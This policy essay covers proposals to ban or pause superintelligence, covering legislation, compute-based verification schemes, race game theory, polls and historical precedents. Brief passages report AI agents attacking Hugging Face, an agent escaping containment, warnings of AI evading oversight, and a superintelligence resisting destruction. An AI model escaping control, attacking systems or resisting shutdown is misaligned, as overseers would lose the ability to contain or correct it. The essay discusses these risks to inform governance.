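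The Vatican has discussed superintelligence but has not called for a ban on it. In a message for New Year's Day 2024, Pope Francis called for a binding international treaty to regulate AI, and that June he urged G7 leaders to ban lethal autonomous weapons. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, mentions the view that AGI might lead to superintelligence. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed the 2025 statement, but his signature does not commit the Church.

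| Call | Type | Object | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy, 2000 | Prohibition | Dangerous research in three fields | Congress funded nanotechnology and ordered studies |
| Open letter, March 2023 | Temporary pause | Training beyond GPT-4 | No moratorium |
| Pope Francis, 2024 | Regulation of AI; prohibition of one use | AI in general; autonomous weapons | No worldwide treaty on either |
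| Statement, October 2025 | Conditional prohibition | Superintelligence | Sanders quoted it in a bill |
| British parliamentarians, 2025 | Regulation | The most powerful systems | No government bill |
| Sanders's data centre bill, March 2026 | Temporary moratorium | New AI data centres | Sent to committee; no vote on record |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, September 2026 | Permanent prohibition and temporary pause | Superintelligence; advanced AI | No vote on record |
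| British backbench bill, 2026 | Prohibition | Superintelligence | Ministers refused to back it |

Governments have banned particular uses of AI, such as some kinds of social scoring under the European Union's AI Act. The European code of practice is probably the closest any government has come to prohibiting a level of capability, but it lets each company judge whether a model's risk is acceptable. The 2025 statement would instead leave that decision to scientists and the public.

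### Can anyone define it?

Sanders and Casar themselves had trouble defining superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of 3 September, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor might have argued that chatbots already on sale qualified. Three weeks later, their definition required a system to exceed people across most domains, or to be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

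The narrower definition is still flawed because nobody can test whether a system meets it until the system exists. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but a machine able to disempower humanity might stop officials from destroying it.

The best reply is to prohibit something measurable that comes earlier. That could be a quantity of computing power, which European and American laws already use as a threshold, or an activity. Casar, for example, said the bill would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". Legislators could draw that line without measuring intelligence, but they would still have to distinguish AI that replaces researchers from AI that helps them, which is difficult now that AI writes much of the code at leading companies.

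Others reject the premise, including the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who wrote in November that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger is the people who control existing AI. If she is right, a ban would do little harm in itself, but campaigning for one could distract legislators from surveillance and automated warfare.

### Can anyone verify a ban?

Joy thought verification difficult but possible. It gets harder, he observed, the more the forbidden work resembles legitimate work, and he expected companies to resist inspections that might expose their secrets. AI research looks much the same whether or not it leads to superintelligence, so most proposals concentrate on the computers. The number of chips that a training run needs is roughly

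N = F / (s · t)

where F is the total number of operations, s is the number that each chip completes per second, and t is the length of the run in seconds. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, manages about 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American state laws, would therefore occupy about 29,000 of them for 100 days. A cluster of that size uses tens of megawatts and is hard to hide.

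Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a log of the training run, and inspectors could check the log by repeating small parts of the run and comparing the results with the fingerprints. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up an unmonitored stock.

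In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a stricter treaty led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of clusters larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent. By the formula above, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the training limit, but about 290 would reach it in 100 days and fit in a modest server room.

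These proposals are better evidence that verification is possible in principle than that it would work in practice. Better algorithms could make the treaty's limits outdated, along with the thresholds in existing laws. An intelligence explosion might also come from running thousands of copies of an existing model as researchers, which a limit on training would not prevent. The institute's treaty would therefore restrict some research as well, a return to Joy's more drastic idea of limiting knowledge.

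### Would rivals ignore it?

Countries may race even if they know the danger, and the economist James Miller thought companies had a similar incentive. *Elites and AI*, a collection of opinions, quotes his comparison to betting on a racehorse that has poor odds, when the world will end if she loses. Miller argued that a gambler would bet everything on her, because if she lost, the money would no longer matter. The economist Robin Hanson called Miller's assumptions extreme and unlikely.

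Anna Salamon, then a researcher at the same institute, gives the best reply in that collection. She argues that somebody would have benefited if Germany had built the atomic bomb first, but nobody would benefit from an AI that kills everyone. A government that believes this has a reason to keep to a ban even if it distrusts its rivals. The argument doesn't apply to a government that expects to control the AI it builds, so an agreement depends partly on persuading each side that it could not control such an AI.

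A ban in one country alone is harder to defend. Sanders and Casar would make it American policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere, but their pause at home would begin immediately. The 2023 letter called for a verifiable pause that included "all key actors". An American pause could still help if it made an offer to Beijing more credible, but it would also give up something that American negotiators could have traded.

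### Would the benefits be lost?

In a 2000 reply to Joy, Kurzweil asked whether people with cancer should be told that researchers had cancelled their treatments because somebody might misuse the technology. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, another reply to Joy, called relinquishment "ethically appalling". Amodei and others now make the same argument about AI.

Supporters of a ban answer that most of the benefits don't require superintelligence. The preamble to the 2025 statement praises AI tools for health and prosperity, and the British parliamentarians singled out specialised AI for science and medicine. The argument is persuasive for a program that designs drugs, but less so for problems that only a greater intelligence could solve, if there are any. The statement would postpone those benefits, while Sanders and Casar's bill would rule them out altogether. Their pause on advanced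 AI would also delay some useful systems that are far from superintelligent.

### What the public wants

The Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025. In it, 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The 64% includes both people who would accept superhuman AI once it is proven safe and people who want a permanent ban, so it supports the institute's statement better than it supports Sanders and Casar's bill. The institute also published the survey to promote its own campaign, and few people would object to waiting for proof of safety if nobody mentions competition with China or the cures that a delay could forgo.

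In surveys, larger majorities favour regulating AI. In the spring of 2025 Gallup asked about 3,100 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or let it develop as fast as possible with fewer rules. Keeping the rules was the choice of 80%. After the November 2026 elections Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global problems, cited a similar figure of four in five. He also said 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, but he gives neither the wording nor the sample for these figures. None of these questions mentions a ban, so a politician who cites them as support for one overstates the results.

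Wiblin nevertheless expects "ban superintelligence" to become the slogan after the next serious AI accident, because it is easy to explain. The idea already unites people who agree on little else. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Bannon have both campaigned against data centres. But Wiblin estimates that AI was only the fourth or fifth most important issue in the November elections, so most members of Congress could still vote against a ban without much fear of losing their seats over it.

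## Why do informed people in power respond so differently?

Leaders who hear the same warning about AI often want opposite responses. On 16 April 2026 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives discussed AI with executives and academics (Office of Rep. Dave Min, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026). Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race meant that people might be "engineering our own destruction". Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said he didn't trust Congress to put sensible safeguards in place.

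Some of the differences come from ignorance. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, told The Epoch Times that most lawmakers had not yet heard of superintelligence. But Vance, Altman, Amodei and Sanders have all heard the argument, and they want different policies. Much of their disagreement could come from different estimates of how much danger rushing adds, what a rival will do, and how bad it would be if the rival won.

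### The hopeful argument

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked whether the world's elites would "navigate the creation of AI just fine". In a follow-up, *Elites and AI*, he answered "probably not". He had first set out a hopeful argument, whose structure he credited to Carl Shulman, though he noted that Shulman might not endorse the details:

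1. Visible signs will probably come before human-level AI, because new ideas take years to refine and performance in fields such as vision and speech improves fairly smoothly.
2. Leaders who see the signs will become concerned and take safety measures, as they did with asteroids.
3. The measures will work. Leaders can find good experts by simple markers such as Nobel prizes, and early AI systems can help to make later ones safe.

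Muehlhauser thought there was a more than 10% chance that no visible signs would appear. He also thought that elites often fail to act effectively even with plenty of warning, and he expected their measures to be inadequate.

The first step has held up well so far, because Anthropic's figures, METR's measurement and the attack on Hugging Face all became public in 2026. But much of the best evidence stays inside the companies, so the people building the systems see the signs most clearly.

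Officials then became concerned, though not equally. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, warned in his annual lecture about AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". Lord Fairfax of Cameron quoted him in a House of Lords debate in January, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). In September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, joined calls for a pause, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. She reasoned that if the developers were clear about the danger, Europe should be too. President Trump heard the same developers that month and said the United States would not slow down.

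It is too early to judge the third step, because most of the measures are voluntary or new. Two predictions in *Elites and AI* suggest what a test would look like. The AI researcher Paul Christiano expected people to get practice on slightly easier, less dangerous control problems before facing each hard one. The cryptographer Wei Dai expected "a last-minute scramble by mainstream elites" that would probably come too late. The events of 2026 fit both. OpenAI contained the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and it paused some of its training, which is the kind of practice Christiano had in mind. But another agent escaped in September, and Washington produced its voluntary accord nine days later.

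### When hurrying pays

Leaders who see the signs and want to be safe may still hurry. In *Singularity rising*, the economist James Miller (2012) explained why with a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. He imagined that the American and Chinese militaries could each develop superhuman AI slowly or quickly. Going slowly would make a catastrophe less likely, but either side might hurry to win if it knew the other would go slowly. Miller thought superhuman AI would be far more useful militarily than atomic weapons because the winner could shut down its rival's project.

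Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that victory is worth 1, and that defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0. If both sides go slowly, each has an even chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe is 5%. If only one side hurries, it wins 90% of the time, but the risk is 20%. If both hurry, the chances are even again and the risk is 30%. Each side's expected value is its chance of winning multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe:

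| Our choice | Rival goes slowly | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 0.475 | 0.08 |
| Hurry | 0.72 | 0.35 |

When a rival's victory is worth nothing to either side, as in the contest between Washington and Beijing, both sides hurry, and each ends up with 0.35 instead of 0.475.

The result depends on what each side believes. Let r be the risk when only one side hurries, and v the value to us of a safe victory by the rival. If everything else stays the same, hurrying against a slow rival pays only as long as

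(1 − r) · (0.9 + 0.1v) > 0.475 · (1 + v)

If a rival's victory is worth nothing (v = 0), hurrying is the better choice until its risk exceeds about 47%. That limit falls to 25% if a rival's victory is worth 0.5. If we don't care who wins (v = 1), it falls to 5%, the same as the risk of going slowly, so hurrying isn't justified if it adds any risk. Two ministers could therefore both accept Good's argument and put the risk of hurrying at 35%, yet disagree about what to do. One would hurry because she thinks a rival's victory would be worthless, while the other would wait because he values it at 0.5.

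Waiting is much harder to justify once the rival is racing. At v = 0, racing too is the better choice unless it would raise the risk from 20% to more than 84%. At v = 0.5, the limit is about 41%. A government that believes its rival is racing can therefore choose to race at a level of risk that it would reject if its rival were waiting.

The size of the danger also matters less than how much caution reduces it. Suppose catastrophe is 80% likely if both sides go slowly and 85% likely if one hurries. At v = 0, hurrying against a slow rival is worth 0.135, while going slowly is worth 0.10. Someone who is very frightened but thinks caution does little to reduce the danger therefore has a reason to race, as in Miller's bet on the horse. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, which gives him a reason to want everyone to slow down.

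In TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, current and former White House insiders describe losing the lead to China as the bigger danger, which corresponds to a low v. Voters seem to value losing the lead differently. According to Digi24, majorities in several Western countries told pollsters in September that they would accept falling behind if it meant developing AI more responsibly. But the question didn't describe falling behind as domination by a hostile state, and the answers might change if it did.

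Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, the first version of their race model, let each team choose any level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its level of safety. The team with the highest score wins, and it avoids disaster with probability s. If nobody knows how capable anybody is, each team's best choice is

s = μ / (e · n), up to a maximum of 1

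Here n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them (1 − v in the simpler game) and μ is how much capability varies, relative to what a team gains by skipping all precautions. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, s is 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. Halving the enmity raises s to 1, so none do. With five teams and full enmity, 80% of races end in disaster. How much competitors dislike each other can therefore determine whether they act cautiously or recklessly, even if they agree about the technology.

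When governments or companies estimate the risk differently, the one with the lowest estimate may determine how fast the others move. Shulman and Armstrong pointed out that the powers with the most optimistic estimates of the risk, or the most cavalier attitudes to it, would be more likely to take the lead. If ten companies estimate the risk honestly but make different errors, the one that underestimates it most has the least reason to wait, and the others then face a rival that is hurrying.

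These models leave out war with a threatened rival, which AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* lists among the dangers of racing. They also treat the decision as a single choice. Real governments can respond to each other over months, which makes cooperation easier if they can see what the other side is doing.

### Distance and disbelief

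Many people who know the argument say the danger is too far off to matter. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 42% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. If distance were the main reason for inaction, those who expected AGI soon would do the most about it. The White House fit this pattern in 2016, when it thought general AI was decades away and left its policy unchanged.

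This explanation does not fit Rishi Sunak, who set up Britain's institute in 2023 while telling people not to lose sleep over the danger. It also does not fit Vance, who had read a scenario in which an intelligence explosion was only a few years away and would not commit to a pause. The heads of the leading laboratories expect superhuman AI sooner than almost anyone, and they are building it. Expecting it soon gives people a reason to prepare, but also a reason to build faster if they have competitors.

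Sincere disbelief explains more. Someone who doubts the danger should expect people to be able to control advanced AI, and the survey of experts supports this. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), participants who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on the claim that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, while those who thought nobody should ever build AGI averaged 1.8. The survey can't show which view came first, since people who want AGI for other reasons may be more willing to believe it can be controlled.

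Skeptics also differ in how far they dismiss the risk. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told the House roundtable, "I don't think it's going to kill us", but he also wanted the government to fund AI safety research seriously. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said in 2023 that the most advanced AI systems "freaked" him out. A year later, as co-chair of the House task force on AI, he said that being scared was not enough to legislate on, and that he needed to know what harm a law was meant to stop. That standard is reasonable for most laws, but it is hard to meet for an intelligence explosion. Nobody can document the harm beforehand, so legislators can become informed and alarmed without changing their votes.

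Founders such as Legg and Altman publicly described AI as a grave danger before they had anything to sell, so disbelief in the danger doesn't explain how they responded.

### Experts and ridicule

Politicians who defer to experts should change position when the experts do. Von der Leyen's speech is the clearest case, since she cited the developers' warnings as her reason. Experts have become more worried. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

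Deference to experts explains less when experts disagree, because politicians can then choose among them. When a peer asked the British government in December 2025 what assessment it had made of superintelligent AI, Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" but that the possibility "must be taken seriously". The government had an institute of specialists, a warning from the head of MI5 and a manifesto promise to legislate, but it still did not introduce a bill. Some politicians also give more weight to fame than to expertise. At a hearing of Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights, the warning that AI might "redesign itself at an ever increasing rate" was a quotation from Stephen Hawking, a physicist.

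If fear of ridicule were keeping politicians quiet, they would say little until a few colleagues spoke up, and then many would follow at once. Something like this has happened in Britain. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes 140 introductory briefings she gave for ControlAI between September 2024 and February 2026. All but 14 were to parliamentarians, and the rest were to their staff alone. At first, MPs and staffers told her that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win. The number then grew steadily to between 40 and 50, and growth sped up as supporters began to introduce colleagues. By February 2026 more than 100 had signed, and by July more than 125 backed the campaign, Fortune (2026) reported.

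The account comes from the campaigner, who has an interest in showing that briefings work. She acknowledges other causes, including letters from constituents, sexualised deepfakes and visible progress in AI. Introductions from colleagues could also speed up recruitment even if nobody feared ridicule. Still, the early advice she received, which turned out to be wrong, is good evidence that people in Parliament expected the subject to embarrass their colleagues.

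Fear of ridicule explains why people in power stay silent better than it explains the policies they choose. British politicians now talk openly about superintelligence, but ministers have refused to back a ban. Trump and Sacks, who have publicly dismissed demands for restraint, don't seem to be hiding a fear they would be embarrassed to admit.

### Mandates and money

A politician can be convinced of the danger and still not know what to do. Halfway through one briefing, a British parliamentarian stopped García Martínez and asked, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The danger isn't specific to any one constituency, and a single legislator has no means of stopping it. A health regulator or police force worried about an intelligence explosion would also have no obvious power over AI research.

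A mandate has not always led to action, which suggests that the lack of one is not the main obstacle. In 2003 Congress instructed the nanotechnology programme to consider superhuman AI, with almost no visible effect. The British institute has a mandate to study the danger but cannot require a company to act. Meanwhile, a committee on human rights took up self-improving AI although no one had made it responsible for the subject. Presidents and legislatures can create mandates, so the absence of one is their choice. Trump, for example, set up his Super Intelligence Force within weeks of the September warnings.

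A company that slows down alone may only fall behind its rivals. Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian report, points out that if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to slow down together, they might break American competition law. Executives can therefore honestly say that they favour a slower pace but need the government's help to adopt one. They can also use the legal obstacle as an excuse, and the best test is whether they support a law that would remove it.

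Commercial interest predicts that companies will resist rules that cost them money and that politicians who depend on the industry will help them. García Martínez quotes a count of the federal lobbyists whom four companies employed in 2024:

| Company | Federal lobbyists |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 126 |
| Alphabet | 90 |
| Meta | 65 |
| OpenAI | 18 |
| Total | 299 |

These lobbyists also work on other issues, such as taxes and postal rates, so the count overstates the effort devoted to AI. She also reports that technology companies and investors were preparing to spend up to $200 million in the 2026 elections against politicians they thought did too little to support AI.

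Financial interest is a poor explanation for what leaders say about the danger, because it can be used to explain opposite statements. Huang profits by dismissing the danger, and some critics think Amodei profits by proclaiming it. Financial interest better explains the details of legislation, such as the very high threshold for government action in Anthropic's draft bill. It doesn't explain Vance's fear of Chinese AI, or why Bannon, who has no AI company to protect, wants a ban while Sacks did not.

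It is hardest to explain why some people who accept that AI might cause a catastrophe still build it or refuse to pause. They have spoken openly about a danger they consider near, so distance, disbelief and ridicule don't account for their choice. They say a rival would go ahead anyway, and in Miller's game that assumption makes hurrying the better choice. This explanation is convenient for them, but the game shows that a sincere person could reach the same conclusion.

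### Surveys of officials

Few surveys have asked officials about AI, and their main published findings don't concern an intelligence explosion. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and townships in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 504 in 2023, after it. Agreement with the statement "AI should be regulated by the government" rose from 56% to 74%, and the share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

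Hatz and colleagues also found that Democrats and Republicans held similar views on most of AI's risks and benefits but differed more over policy. In 2023, 84% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans favoured regulation. This supports the idea that people can agree about a danger but disagree about the response, though here the likely reason is their general attitude to government rather than different judgements about an AI race. García Martínez noticed that a British politician's party mattered less in her briefings than a background in computer science or an interest in problems that require collective action, such as the environment.

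Only 30% of the American officials felt informed enough to make decisions about AI, while 52% did not. In Britain, YouGov surveyed a representative sample of 108 MPs in May 2023 for Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), and found that 44% were optimistic about AI but only 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. People who feel uninformed have good reason to rely on experts or party leaders, so it is risky to treat their answers as settled judgements. Both surveys also predate the events of 2026.

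The most recent survey has a more relevant question but less suitable respondents. Povaddo's *THE TIPPING POINT IS HERE* (2026) reports that 41% of 151 American "public policy experts" and 29% of 150 European ones called AI an existential threat to humanity in January 2026. Support for more regulation was 92% among the Americans and 70% among the Europeans. Povaddo, a research firm, recruited the respondents from its own panel and defined them as people who help to shape, influence or analyse policy in their daily work. This definition includes advocates and analysts as well as legislators and their staff, so the figures don't show what officials think. The exact wording of the questions is in a report that costs $500.

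Subject to that caution, the Americans were more worried than the Europeans and had weaker rules. Povaddo suggests that Europe's AI Act may have reassured the Europeans. If so, alarm can result from weak policy as well as lead to strong policy, and a survey taken at one time cannot separate the two effects.

### Nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA and climate change

Muehlhauser suggested learning from how elites had handled earlier dangers. Optimists often cite nuclear weapons. Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, noted in *Elites and AI* that countries had used only two of them in war although more than 10,000 existed. But leaders showed this restraint after Hiroshima had shown what the weapons did, and after rivals could retaliate. According to TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the American monopoly lasted only about four years. The first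 treaty limiting nuclear tests came in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis and eighteen years after Hiroshima. An intelligence explosion might not leave that much time to reach an agreement.

A closer parallel is the fear that a nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere, since that danger came from developing the weapon rather than using it. Manhattan Project scientists judged this extremely improbable after informal calculations, and did a more formal analysis only after the tests. Shulman and Armstrong conclude that the episode reveals little about whether leaders would give up a decisive advantage to avoid a global catastrophe, because the calculated risk was so low that they never had to choose. With AI, leaders may have to make that choice on less certain evidence, since nobody can calculate the risk of losing control the way physicists calculated the risk of igniting the atmosphere.

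The best example of researchers pausing their own work comes from research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments. The pause lasted about seven months, and scientists appear to have respected it almost everywhere. In February 1975 participants at the Asilomar conference agreed on safety precautions that would allow most of the work to resume. The US National Institutes of Health turned similar precautions into rules for the research it funded in 1976.

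Several things made that pause easier than one in AI would be. The researchers were few and mostly knew each other, public agencies funded most of them, and the modern biotechnology industry had hardly begun. No government believed that the first laboratory to finish would dominate the world. In 2026 AI companies have paused particular kinds of training for weeks, but each did so alone while its rivals continued. Biologists later relaxed many of the rules when the feared accidents didn't happen. AI developers could hope to do the same only if they can study dangerous systems without releasing them, as biologists could study bacteria in sealed laboratories.

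Climate change is evidence for both answers to Muehlhauser's question. The hopeful argument counts the large sums that governments spend on it as evidence that elites respond to warnings, while he listed it among their failures. Both are right, because governments have made an effort but haven't solved the problem. President Johnson's science advisers described the danger in 1965, and governments signed a framework treaty in 1992. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since then. Awareness, expert agreement and a treaty were not enough to prevent this when each country gained from its own emissions and shared the damage with everyone else.

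By Shulman's argument, however, selfishness should help more with AI than with the climate. A leader who burns coal mostly harms other people, many of them not yet born, whereas a leader who loses control of a superintelligence may die within the year. That incentive would be strong, but only for leaders who think their own project might fail. Delay is also worse with AI, because cutting emissions late still prevents some warming, while a safety measure that arrives after an intelligence explosion may be useless.
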